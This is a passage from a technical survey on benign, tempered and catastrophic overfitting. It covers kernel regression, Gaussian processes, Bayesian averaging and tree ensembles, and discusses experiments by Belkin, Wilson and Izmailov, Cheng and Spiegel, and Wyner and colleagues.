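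Take three training inputs at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and compare two common kernels. The Laplace kernel is e^(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp corner where x = x′. The Gaussian kernel is e^(−(x − x′)²), which is smooth everywhere. The formula gives these weights:

| New input | Kernel | Weight on y₁ | Weight on y₂ | Weight on y₃ | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Laplace | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50s² |
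| 0.05 | Gaussian | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.72s² |
| 0.3 | Laplace | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82s² |
| 0.3 | Gaussian | 0.97 | −2.88 | 2.91 | 17.7s² |

In one dimension, the Laplace kernel predicts from only the nearest training input on each side. The Gaussian kernel fits a smooth curve through all three labels and extends it, so it multiplies the noise almost eighteenfold just past the last input.

The formula gives the exact contribution of each training example to a prediction. But a model trained on 50,000 examples has 50,000 weights for every new input, and single weights can be hard to interpret. In the last row, for example, a higher label at 0.1 lowers the prediction at 0.3 only because of where the other two inputs lie.

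### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

For regression, Mallinar and colleagues define their three regimes by the limit of the expected test error as n grows. The limit is the noise variance s² for benign overfitting, a higher finite value for tempered overfitting, and infinity for catastrophic overfitting. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is a simple example of a tempered method. It always gives a single label a weight of 1, so its excess error stays at s² however much data it has.

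For kernels, the regime depends on the eigenvalues. A kernel breaks functions down into a list of basic patterns, which for common kernels run from smooth to rapidly oscillating. Each pattern has an eigenvalue vᵢ, which is the counterpart of a feature's variance in linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the test error without a ridge penalty:

test error ≈ E × (unlearned signal + s²), where E = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) and Lᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + c)

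Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model learns pattern i. The constant c is set so that the Lᵢ add up to n. If the eigenvalues fall very fast, nearly all of this sum comes from the first n patterns, so ΣLᵢ² is close to n and E is very large, much as at the interpolation threshold in linear regression. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, much of the sum comes from a great many patterns with small Lᵢ, and E stays close to 1.

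| How the eigenvalues fall | Limit of test error | Regime | Kernels in d dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵇ i), with b above 1 | s² | Benign | No well-known kernel |
| i^(−a), with a above 1 | a × s² | Tempered | Laplace and wide ReLU networks, a = 1 + 1/d |
| i^(−log i) or faster | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian |

The ReLU entry in the table refers to the neural tangent kernel of networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This kernel describes how certain infinitely wide networks train. By this formula, such a network and the Laplace kernel both have an excess error of s²/d, which in ten dimensions is a tenth of the noise variance. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes any of these kernels benign, but the model then no longer interpolates.

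Mallinar and colleagues left open what happens for eigenvalues that fit none of these rows. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) answers this using the effective rank r_k from Bartlett's theorem. Overfitting is benign if the ratio k/r_k goes to zero, tempered if the ratio has a positive finite limit, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. For eigenvalues i^(−a), the limit is a − 1, which is also the excess error in units of s².

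The risk formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics. It matched Mallinar's simulations well, but it treats the patterns as random Gaussian features, which real ones are not. We can check it by hand for the Laplace kernel in one dimension. As the training inputs get denser, the fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring labels. At a fraction t of the way across a gap, the fit weights the two labels by 1 − t and t, and the average of (1 − t)² + t² across the gap is 2/3. The true excess error is therefore 2s²/3. The formula gives s², which is in the right regime but 50% too high.

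Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "catastrophic" should mean. A predictor that reproduces the training labels at the training inputs and returns a constant everywhere else has learned nothing, but it counts as tempered because its error is finite. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, prefer to call a method catastrophic if its error can stay above some constant however little noise there is. They report a 2024 result by Medvedev and colleagues that, with enough noise, a Gaussian kernel of any width does at least as badly as that constant predictor.

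This result is about exact fitting rather than the kernel itself. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) advises against using the kernel by default, but calls it "far less dangerous" when the model allows for noise in the labels. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel can learn at nearly the best possible rate when the data determine the kernel's width.

### A voting rule that covers all three regimes

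Barzilai and colleagues also show that the benign case can be narrow. They study an old classification rule in which every training example votes for its own label, with a weight of 1/distanceᵇ. The weight is infinite at distance zero, so the rule reproduces every training label. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example is roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is roughly proportional to i^(−b/d).

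If b is greater than d, these weights have a finite sum, and the nearest few examples determine the prediction. A wrong label then causes errors in a region around it, and overfitting is tempered. If b is less than d, the distant examples together outweigh the near ones because there are so many more of them. The rule can then get whole regions wrong even with almost no noise, so overfitting is catastrophic.

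At b = d the weights, from the nearest example outwards, are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The nearest one per cent of examples have a total weight of about log(n/100), which grows without limit, while the other 99 per cent have about log 100, or 4.6, however large n is. As n grows, the vote therefore becomes local but still averages over more and more examples, so overfitting is benign. Luc Devroye and colleagues proved this in 1998, two decades before the current debate. The improvement is very slow. Even with a million examples, the nearest one per cent have only about twice the weight of the rest.

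### High and low dimension

In high dimension, a curved kernel can supply its own ridge penalty. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, study kernels of the form k(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), where h is a smooth curve and the number of dimensions d grows in proportion to n. Two different inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so x·x′/d is close to zero and h is close to its tangent line there. When we compare an input with itself, x·x/d is close to some larger number τ, where the curve has moved away from the tangent. The matrix K is therefore close to that of a linear kernel with an extra number on the diagonal:

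h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ

This number acts as a ridge penalty, as the weak directions do in linear regression. For h(t) = e^(2t) and τ = 1, it is e² − 1 − 2, or about 4.4. For a linear kernel it is zero, so there is no such penalty.

The penalty helps only if its size suits the data. Liang and Rakhlin calculate upper bounds on the variance and bias parts of the error for 500 examples in 100 dimensions. When a few directions carry most of the variation in the inputs, the variance bound is 14.3 and the bias bound is 0.08. When the variation is spread more evenly, the variance bound falls to 0.19 and the bias bound rises to 1.6. Their main theorem assumes inputs built from independent components. Even where noise does little harm, kernels that depend only on distances and angles can learn only a limited class of functions in high dimension.

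The outcome is different when the dimension stays fixed as the amount of data grows. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, take a smooth true function, add noise of +1 or −1 to each label, and fit the labels exactly with a Laplace kernel. They prove that in any fixed odd dimension the excess error almost certainly stays above a positive constant. This holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data.

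The proof shows that every kernel width causes one of two problems, depending on how the width compares with the typical gap between neighbouring training inputs, which is about n^(−1/d). If the kernel isn't much narrower than the gap, the fitted function cannot change quickly, so each noisy label spoils the predictions in a small ball around it. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n and there are about n of them, so the total spoiled volume doesn't shrink as n grows. A much narrower kernel makes the function drop towards zero between training inputs and miss the signal.

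Simon Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to all fixed dimensions and a range of smoothness. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, extended it to partial fits. They showed that a fitted function has lasting error if its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and it is not much rougher than the minimum-norm fit. Stopping training slightly early therefore does not prevent this error once the model has fitted a fixed share of the noise. *Mind the spikes* also proves that the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks, of any fixed depth, do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension, which gives a rigorous basis for part of Mallinar's table.

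*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harm extends beyond kernel methods. The paper measures a function's roughness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of the function and its derivatives up to order k, each computed from an average of p-th powers. Only p = 2 corresponds to a kernel method. For any p of at least 1, and k between d/p and 1.5d/p, the paper proves that every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum keeps a positive excess error, however large n becomes. The theorem covers many loss functions besides squared error.

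The proof first bounds the minimum norm from above by building a fit out of separate bumps, one for each training input. Many training inputs have noisy labels and are well separated from their neighbours. A function with a norm near the minimum cannot move away from a noisy label quickly enough, so it makes errors all around those inputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly for rougher fits. In three dimensions with k = 2 and p = 2, the case of the Laplace kernel, a fit with m times the minimum norm has an excess error of at least C/m⁶ for some constant C. Doubling the norm divides this lower bound by 64. The theorem also does not apply to smoother functions, those with k above 1.5d/p. Haas and colleagues cover kernels of any Sobolev smoothness on the sphere, but only for the error averaged over training sets.

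### Adding a narrow spike

These theorems do not rule out very rough fits, which Haas and colleagues produce by adding a tall, narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The spike gives each training input some extra similarity to itself and adds almost none between different inputs.

A toy case shows why this works. Suppose the smooth part gives every pair of inputs the same similarity, k = 1, and the spike adds 1 when two inputs are practically identical. With 100 training inputs, K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. At any input away from the training inputs, every label gets a weight of 1/101, so the prediction is close to the average label and the noise adds less than 0.01s² to the error. At a training input, the prediction still equals the label.

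This crude kernel can learn only a constant, but the same calculation works with a kernel that can approximate any continuous function. The spikes add a number to the diagonal of K, so the fit behaves like ridge regression except very close to the training inputs. Haas and colleagues prove that the test error approaches the best possible value in any fixed dimension d if the spikes' width shrinks faster than about n^(−2/d) and their height falls slowly enough. The closest two of n random inputs are about n^(−2/d) apart, so even their spikes hardly overlap. With the right settings, the error also falls at nearly the best possible rate.

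They apply the idea to networks by adding a tiny, high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU function. In one experiment they trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted every label and had close to the lowest possible test error.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows that changing the starting weights produces the same effect with the ordinary ReLU function. Almost all hidden units start out active only on a tiny patch of the sphere from which the inputs come, and the patches shrink as n grows. These units fit the noise while the rest learn the signal. The paper proves that overfitting is benign in any fixed dimension of at least two, for networks of finite width trained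 by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The result proves that a standard architecture can overfit benignly on low-dimensional data, but it is far from practice. In three dimensions, the theorem's best rate requires a width that grows at least as fast as n¹⁰, though a smaller network may well be enough. Park and colleagues leave open whether training from ordinary starting weights can produce such localised units. They also simulated the limiting kernel in three dimensions, where the excess error fell from 0.143s² with 250 examples to 0.0055s² with 4,000. In the largest run, the spikes covered less than a millionth of the sphere, so a new input would almost never land on one.

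### What decides whether fitting noise does harm

Fitting noise exactly can do harm, including in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks on inputs from a sphere in ten dimensions, where the correct label was always 1. With even slight label noise, the networks that fitted the training labels exactly did not learn to predict 1 everywhere, however much data they had.

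The similarity function matters more than whether the model is neural. For example, the Laplace kernel and the wide ReLU network are in the same row of the table. Changing a wide network's non-linear function can give it almost the same kernel as a Gaussian, which makes overfitting catastrophic, while adding a high-frequency sine wave to the function can make overfitting benign. The data matter too, as the role of dimension shows. In linear regression, Barzilai and Shamir found that some exact fits are benign for Gaussian inputs but harmful for two-valued ones. In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) hold the kernel matrix fixed, vary only the labels, and find that the error on new data is low when the labels follow the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and high when they follow those with the smallest.

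None of this theory gives a reason to prefer an exact fit. Both the curved kernels and the spiky ones succeed because they behave like ridge regression, and Haas and colleagues conclude that overfitting is "neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful" when the kernel is right. Even when the labels contain no noise, exact fitting can require more data than another method. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) analyse a linear problem with one informative direction and 50,000 irrelevant ones. The minimum-norm fit needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. A predictor that deliberately overshoots its training labels reaches the same error with about 15.

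It is hard to say which of these theorems applies to a real data set. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images, so it isn't clear whether to treat its dimension as high or fixed. In Mallinar's simulations, the Gaussian kernel's error took more samples to start diverging when the inputs had more dimensions, so a kernel that is catastrophic in the limit may still do well on a given data set. The theorems also assume a similarity function that stays fixed during training, but ordinary networks learn theirs from the data, including the noisy labels.

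## Experiments with kernel machines, Gaussian processes and Bayesian averaging

The theorems about kernels assume idealised inputs or unlimited data, and a set of 50,000 photographs meets neither assumption. A more direct way to compare model classes is to give other models the tests that Zhang and Nakkiran ran on neural networks, often with the same data.

### Kernel machines with zero training error

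Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted Laplace and Gaussian kernels to six data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 in greyscale, SVHN (photographed house numbers), TIMIT and HINT-S (speech recordings), and 20 Newsgroups (messages from online discussion groups).

They fitted each kernel both by solving directly for the minimum-norm solution, which reproduced the training labels almost perfectly, and by gradient descent, checking the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. If exact fitting worsens test error, the best of these five checkpoints should clearly beat the exact fit. The table gives test errors in per cent.

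| Data set | Laplace, exact fit | Laplace, best checkpoint | Gaussian, exact fit | Gaussian, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.75 | 48.79 | 51.56 | 50.74 |
| SVHN | 23.54 | 23.47 | 24.30 | 23.82 |
| TIMIT | 36.51 | 36.50 | 36.61 | 36.56 |
| HINT-S | 12.65 | 12.67 | 13.67 | 13.10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 33.95 | 34.20 | 38.75 | 36.15 |

With the Laplace kernel, the exact fit was never more than 0.07 percentage points worse than the best checkpoint, and on three data sets it was slightly better. With the Gaussian kernel, it was up to 2.6 points worse. The comparison favours early stopping, because the best checkpoint was chosen by its test error. The kernels misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zhang's Inception network, which was trained on colour images, misclassified about 14 per cent.

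The original labels might contain almost no noise, so a method could fit them exactly without fitting much noise. Belkin and colleagues therefore replaced a share of the labels with random ones in both the training and test sets. Replacing a tenth of the labels in a ten-class problem makes about 9 per cent of them wrong, because one random replacement in ten matches the original. A classifier that gets a share e of the original labels wrong then has a measured error of 0.09 + 0.9e. The last column of the next table uses this formula to calculate how well each method, after training on noisy labels, would have predicted the original ones. All figures are for 15,000 MNIST digits.

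| Method | Error with original labels | Error with a tenth of labels replaced | Implied error on original test labels after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel, exact fit | 2.39 | 11.41 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 2.07 | 12.16 | 3.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.6 |

All three methods reproduce every wrong training label. The nearest-neighbour rule also copies those labels onto new digits, so its error triples. The kernels base each prediction on many labels, and the noise raises their error much less.

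The damage also shrank with more data. The Laplace kernel's extra error fell from about 2.1 points with 500 digits to 0.3 with 15,000, and the Gaussian kernel's fell from about 4.0 to 1.4. These figures are rough, because chance variation in the replaced test labels is about 0.3 points. Benign overfitting would produce a decline like this, but tempered overfitting could look the same. In theory, the Laplace kernel has an excess error of s²/d in d dimensions that more data doesn't remove, and this would be hard to see if d is large. A classifier can also tolerate some error in its numerical output before it picks the wrong class.

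Some of the guarantees that fail for networks also fail for kernel machines. Many guarantees for kernels depend on the norm of the fitted function, which measures its size and roughness. Belkin and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian kernel, the norm of any function that fits noisy labels by a fixed margin grows at least as fast as A·exp(Bn^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the dimension of the inputs, and A and B are constants. Most of these guarantees therefore become useless as n grows. In an artificial two-class problem, replacing one per cent of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold but raised the test error only to about one per cent.

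The Laplace kernel fitted purely random labels much faster than the Gaussian kernel did. On MNIST, the Laplace kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, and on SVHN it needed 8 and 21. The Gaussian kernel went from 20 passes to 873 on MNIST and from 46 to 1,066 on SVHN. Zhang's networks, like the Laplace kernel, fitted random labels easily. Belkin and colleagues suspect that the sharp corner in both the Laplace kernel and the ReLU function makes fitting fast. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors when trained on the true labels, so how fast a model memorises noise is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

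### A Gaussian process on random labels

Wilson's argument that deep learning is not so different relies partly on an earlier experiment. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov repeated Zhang's random-label test on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process that used a Gaussian kernel. They trained ten two-class models, one for each class against the rest, and assigned each photograph to the class whose model gave the highest confidence.

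With random labels, the Gaussian process reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and 10.4 per cent on the test set, which is chance level. With the true labels, it reached 72.8 per cent on the training set and 54.3 per cent on the test set. Like the Inception network, it could memorise random labels and still learn something from true ones.

Oddly, the model fits random labels perfectly but misses 27 per cent of the true ones. This is probably because of a shortcut that saved computing time. Each two-class model was trained on every photograph of its own class but on only 10,000 of the others. The cat model was therefore not trained on most of the dogs in the training set, and it could give one of them a high score as a cat. With random labels, a model has no basis for giving a high score to a photograph it wasn't trained on, so the model for the assigned class always gives the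 highest score.

Wilson later described a version of the experiment in which more and more labels are altered. In that version, the Gaussian process always has zero training error, and its test accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered. The claim of zero training error is hard to reconcile with the 72.8 per cent in the earlier paper, so the result for fully random labels is safer to rely on.

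Neither version shows benign overfitting in the strict sense. Accuracy falls steadily but stays well above chance, which looks more like tempered overfitting, though results from a single training-set size can't confirm this.

There is also a difference between fitting classes and fitting numbers. In regression, the average prediction of a Gaussian process is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

where s² is the noise variance that the user assumes and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel regression with a ridge penalty of s², so it passes through the training labels exactly only if the user assumes no noise. A Gaussian-process classifier can put every training example in the right class without matching any target number exactly, which is a weaker condition than the interpolation that most of the kernel theorems assume.

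### Marginal likelihood

Wilson and Izmailov explain the result with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model would produce the observed labels if one drew a function at random from its prior, before any training. For a model with parameters w, it is

p(data) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w) dw

Suppose ten inputs in a row are each labelled A or B. Of the 1,024 possible labellings, 20 are simple, meaning that the letter changes at most once along the row. Suppose also that a model's prior gives half its probability to the simple labellings, in equal shares, and spreads the other half evenly over all 1,024. The marginal likelihood of a simple labelling is then 0.0255, and that of any other is 0.0005. The model can fit any labelling, but it gives a simple one about 50 times the probability of an irregular one.

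If the first eight labels are revealed to be AAAAABBB, the model gives a 95 per cent probability that the last two are BB. If they are ABBABAAB, the model fits them equally well but gives each of the four possible endings a probability of 25 per cent. This toy model thus passes Zhang's test, because it fits random labels, predicts at chance after training on them, and predicts well after training on a simple pattern.

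The same model fails the strict test of benign overfitting. If one label is changed, so that the first eight are AABAABBB, no simple labelling fits them. The model still reproduces all eight labels, but its predictions for the other two are only guesses.

Wilson and Izmailov estimated the marginal likelihood on real photographs as they corrupted more of the labels. It fell both for a Gaussian process on two classes of CIFAR-10 and for a small Bayesian ResNet. The estimates are approximate because they used a lower bound for the Gaussian process and a simple Gaussian approximation around one trained solution for the ResNet. The results still support the claim that both priors assign higher probability to the real labels than to random ones, even though both models can fit either. Wilson also uses the marginal likelihood to connect these models to PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds.

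### Large models and priors over functions

Many Bayesians had never regarded a large number of parameters as dangerous. Wilson and Izmailov quote David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesians by then commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. In 1996 Radford Neal showed that Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes as their hidden layer grows without limit. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to a weighted sum of infinitely many bump-shaped functions.

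In a Bayesian model, the parameters matter only through the functions they produce. For example, suppose a polynomial on inputs between −1 and 1 has coefficients with independent priors, with mean zero and variances 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. All the terms from x¹⁰ upwards together add less than 0.000002 to the prior variance of the function's value. A polynomial of degree 1,000 therefore gives practically the same prior over functions as one of degree 9, although it has a hundred times as many coefficients.

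If every coefficient has the same prior variance, the high powers matter much more. Christopher Bishop argues in his 2006 textbook that the marginal likelihood favours polynomials of intermediate degree, but Wilson attributes this well-known result to the equal variances. In 2000, Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that the marginal likelihood can favour large models when the variances shrink for higher-order terms.

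A network's architecture also shapes its prior over functions. Wilson and Izmailov cite a result from Zhang's paper, in which a Gaussian kernel reached 54 per cent test accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. When the experimenters first passed the images through a convolutional network with random weights, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. The weights were untrained, so the gain came from the network's structure.

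This account requires a prior that suits the problem, and nothing in the Bayesian calculation ensures that. The same calculation with a prior that favoured irregular labellings would give bad predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues see the same gap in explanations that appeal to simplicity.

### Whether Bayesian models show double descent

In linear regression, whether Bayesian averaging avoids a peak in test error depends on how the model treats noise. Suppose there are p independent features, the signal has strength r², and the noise has variance s². A Bayesian who knows these values and gives each weight a Gaussian prior with variance r²/p makes the same predictions as ridge regression with penalty ps²/r². Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, more data never increases the expected test error. The expected test error of a Bayesian model with the right prior and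 noise level therefore has no peak as the data grow.

A Bayesian who wrongly assumes that the labels are free of noise can see a very large one. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) studies networks with many layers but no non-linear function. For Gaussian inputs, a signal of strength 1 and a well-chosen prior, the error with a training examples per input dimension is

1/a − a + s²/(1 − a) for a below 1

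s²/(a − 1) for a above 1

With s² = 0.2, this gives 1.38 at a = 0.75, about 20 at a = 0.99, and 0.2 at a = 2. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, as in ordinary least squares, because the posterior is computed as if the noisy labels were exact.

Bayesians studied how many terms a polynomial should have long before anyone spoke of double descent. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), by Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov, draws on that literature, including work on Bayesian interpolation and on polynomials of random degree.

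No one can compute the posterior exactly for deep networks, so the evidence comes from approximations. Wilson and Izmailov trained ResNets of varying width on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 10 or 20 per cent of them corrupted. Ordinary training produced a peak in test error, and the peak was largest with corrupted labels. They then tried two approximate Bayesian averages. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian around one trained solution and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it, made the peak smaller. MultiSWAG does the same around several independently trained solutions, and its test error fell steadily as the networks widened.

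This is good evidence that the peak is a property of single fitted networks and that averaging can remove it. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because averaging many noisy predictors reduces variance whether or not they come from a posterior. Averaging also makes the predictions harder to interpret. With 20 per cent corrupted labels, MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks, so explaining a particular answer would mean inspecting 200 networks instead of one.

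### Cheng and Spiegel's test with random labels

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried to isolate the part of the error that comes from relying on a single fit. They measured test loss by cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, and guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.303 nats.

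They first prove an upper bound on the excess test loss of a network that fits its training data as closely as possible:

excess loss ≤ approximation and shift + regret + prior cost + single-fit gap

The approximation-and-shift term reflects how far the true distribution is from the closest one in the model class. Regret is the worst-case loss that even the best strategy incurs because the member of the class that produced the data is unknown. The prior cost is the extra worst-case loss from the chosen prior, and the single-fit gap is the extra loss from using one fitted model instead of the Bayesian average. Regret can't decrease as a model class expands, so it can't make the loss fall again after the peak.

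When the labels are purely random, the approximation-and-shift term is zero, because the best possible prediction is 10 per cent for every class and any of the networks can produce it by setting its last-layer weights to zero.

Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At each width, they ran ordinary training eight times and also ran eight chains of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each training step and pulls the weights towards a Gaussian prior. In the long run, each chain should sample weights in proportion to their posterior probability. They kept ten sets of weights from each chain and averaged the predicted probabilities.

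With random labels, the loss of the single networks peaked near the interpolation threshold. At width 14 it averaged 8.659 nats, compared with 2.303 nats for the approximate Bayesian average, which is the value for uniform guessing. Both were right about a tenth of the time, as any predictor must be with random labels, so the single networks had the higher loss because their predictions were more confident. A network would have a loss of 8.66 nats if it gave 99.94 per cent probability to one class for every photograph and was wrong nine times out of ten.

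Averaging alone cannot explain a loss as low as 2.303. Eighty independent networks as confident as the ordinary ones, each predicting a random class, would still have an average loss of about 2.37 nats, because their predictions would not be spread evenly across the classes. The individual SGLD networks must therefore have been much less confident than the ordinary ones, which suggests that they never fitted the random labels closely. The approximate posterior probably works here as the ridge penalty does in linear regression, by keeping the model from fitting the noise.

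A comparison with plain ensembles supports this reading. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. With purely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it. With 20 per cent random labels, the classification error fell steadily with width once the average included 32 networks or more.

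The 20 per cent case is closer to ordinary practice. The single networks again had a clear peak in cross-entropy, while the SGLD average had no pronounced peak. The SGLD average also reduced the peak in classification error. These runs cannot isolate the single-fit gap, because the approximation-and-shift term may no longer be zero.

### Forests and Bayesian trees

Cheng and Spiegel ran a similar comparison on tree ensembles, using 10,000 MNIST digits. They let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted the training data, then kept the number of leaves fixed and added up to 19 more trees. The forest's test loss peaked around the interpolation threshold and dropped sharply as they added trees. The peak was higher when the training labels were random.

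They compared this with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which averages over many sums of small trees drawn from a posterior. BART's loss was much lower near the threshold, and with random labels it stayed near log 10.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the network experiment. A fully grown tree gives a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, so a single mistake would make the loss infinite. Cheng and Spiegel replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹², which caps the loss from each mistake at 27.6 nats and largely determines the height of the peak. This form of BART also predicts numbers that they had to clip and rescale into probabilities, and their theorem doesn't apply to the result. The descent begins where they switch from adding leaves to adding trees, so the horizontal axis measures something different after the peak.

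### How good the approximate posteriors are

The theorem that links these measurements to the single-fit gap assumes independent draws from the exact posterior. Cheng and Spiegel checked their sampler with longer chains and smaller steps. The average loss changed by at most 0.019 nats with 20 per cent random labels and by 0.0003 with purely random ones, which is very small compared with a gap of more than 6 nats. The predictions changed more, and with 20 per cent random labels, between 6.5 and 11.7 per cent of the predicted probability shifted to other classes. They conclude that these checks "do not establish convergence". The large difference in loss is therefore a reliable measurement, but it may not be the exact difference between a single fit and the true Bayesian average.

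Better sampling might not improve the predictions either. Wilson and Izmailov discuss experiments by Florian Wenzel and colleagues in which Bayesian networks with the standard posterior sometimes predicted worse than ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks did better with a "cold" posterior, which gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. Wilson and Izmailov reply that every model is wrong in some respect, so there is no reason to expect the standard weighting to be best. That is a reasonable defence of cold posteriors, but it means that the success of Bayesian networks doesn't come from the prior and Bayes' rule alone.

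### Shared phenomena and shared causes

These experiments show that models other than neural networks can fit random labels and still learn from real ones, and can have a peak in test loss at the interpolation threshold. Belkin and colleagues also conclude that depth is unlikely to matter much for the good performance of models that fit their training data exactly, since a kernel machine is in effect a two-layer network with a fixed first layer.

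These experiments show that the effect doesn't require depth, but they don't show what produces it in deep networks, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. For example, the Laplace and Gaussian kernels had similar test errors, although the Laplace kernel took 21 passes to memorise SVHN's random labels and the Gaussian kernel took 1,066. Averaging lowers the peak for both networks and trees, but this is weak evidence that the peaks have the same cause, because averaging reduces variance from any source.

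The replications also leave out much of what makes networks useful. The Gaussian process reached 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 32 points below Zhang's Inception network at 86 per cent. Wilson and Izmailov suggest that feature learning explains part of this gap, so they warn against replacing networks with their infinitely wide Gaussian-process limits.

Belkin's later survey, *Fit without fear* (2021), is more cautious than the 2018 paper. Belkin still regards kernels as a key to deep learning, but he also cites work on networks that remain non-linear throughout training, and on functions that networks can learn and kernels cannot. He writes that "the jury is still out" on whether kernels can fully explain generalisation in neural networks.

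## Experiments with decision trees and boosting, and the dispute over counting parameters

Tree ensembles use neither a fixed similarity function nor trained weights, so they resemble neural networks less than kernel machines do. Tree ensembles have fitted their training data exactly for decades. AdaBoost, a boosting method from 1996, gives more weight after each round to the examples the latest tree got wrong. It often reaches zero training error within a few rounds, and its test error then keeps falling. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that AdaBoost and random forests predict well because they fit every training example.

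### How averaging confines a noisy label

A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample of n random draws, with replacement, from the n training examples. Each split uses one of a few randomly chosen features, and splitting continues until every leaf contains a single class. Each example appears in about 63 per cent of the bootstrap samples, and every tree trained on it reproduces its label. With enough trees, the majority vote for that example almost always matches its label, even if that label is wrong.

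When a wrongly labelled example sits among correctly labelled ones, every tree trained on it must cut out a region around it. In the plots by Wyner and colleagues, these regions are often thin strips, and they differ from tree to tree because each tree was trained on different examples and features. A new input close to the mislabelled example falls inside only a minority of these regions, so the majority vote is still correct.

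The size of the mistaken region matters a great deal. Suppose a square is divided into 20 × 20 cells, with 20 training points arranged so that each row and each column contains one. The right answer is the same everywhere, but five of the points have the wrong label. Three classifiers can all fit every training label and still have very different errors. The first is wrong only in the cells of the five mislabelled points, which make up 1.25 per cent of the square. The second uses only the horizontal position, so it has to get five whole columns wrong and has the highest error, 25 per cent. The third is a sum of one-split trees, which can be wrong only where the mislabelled points' five rows and five columns cross, giving an error of 6.25 per cent. With more points and the same share of wrong labels, only the first classifier's error shrinks towards zero.

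Wyner and colleagues tested real ensembles on a similar problem, with 400 points in a square and 80 wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 21 per cent of the square, AdaBoost 13 per cent and a random forest 6 per cent. They then moved to 20 dimensions, with 5,000 training examples and 1,000 wrong labels. AdaBoost misclassified 14.3 per cent of new inputs after nine rounds, 1.75 per cent after 100 and 0.08 per cent after 1,000.

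These problems are easy in that a rule that ignored the input would make no mistakes. In a harder problem, the methods had to learn a circle from 1,000 points with 10 per cent label noise. AdaBoost and the forest both had a test error of about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best possible rule, 18 per cent for a single pruned tree and 20 per cent for nearest neighbour. The experiment used only one sample size, so we can't tell whether the gap of about three points from the best possible rule would disappear with more data, as benign overfitting in the strict sense requires.

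The evidence that exact fitting *causes* the good predictions is weaker. The pruned tree doesn't fit the data exactly, but it also differs from the forest in not averaging over many trees. *To Bag is to Prune* (Goulet Coulombe, 2020) cites Duroux and Scornet's result that forests of pruned trees, grown without bootstrap samples, can do about as well as standard forests with well-chosen settings. Exact fitting may therefore be harmless but unnecessary in a forest.

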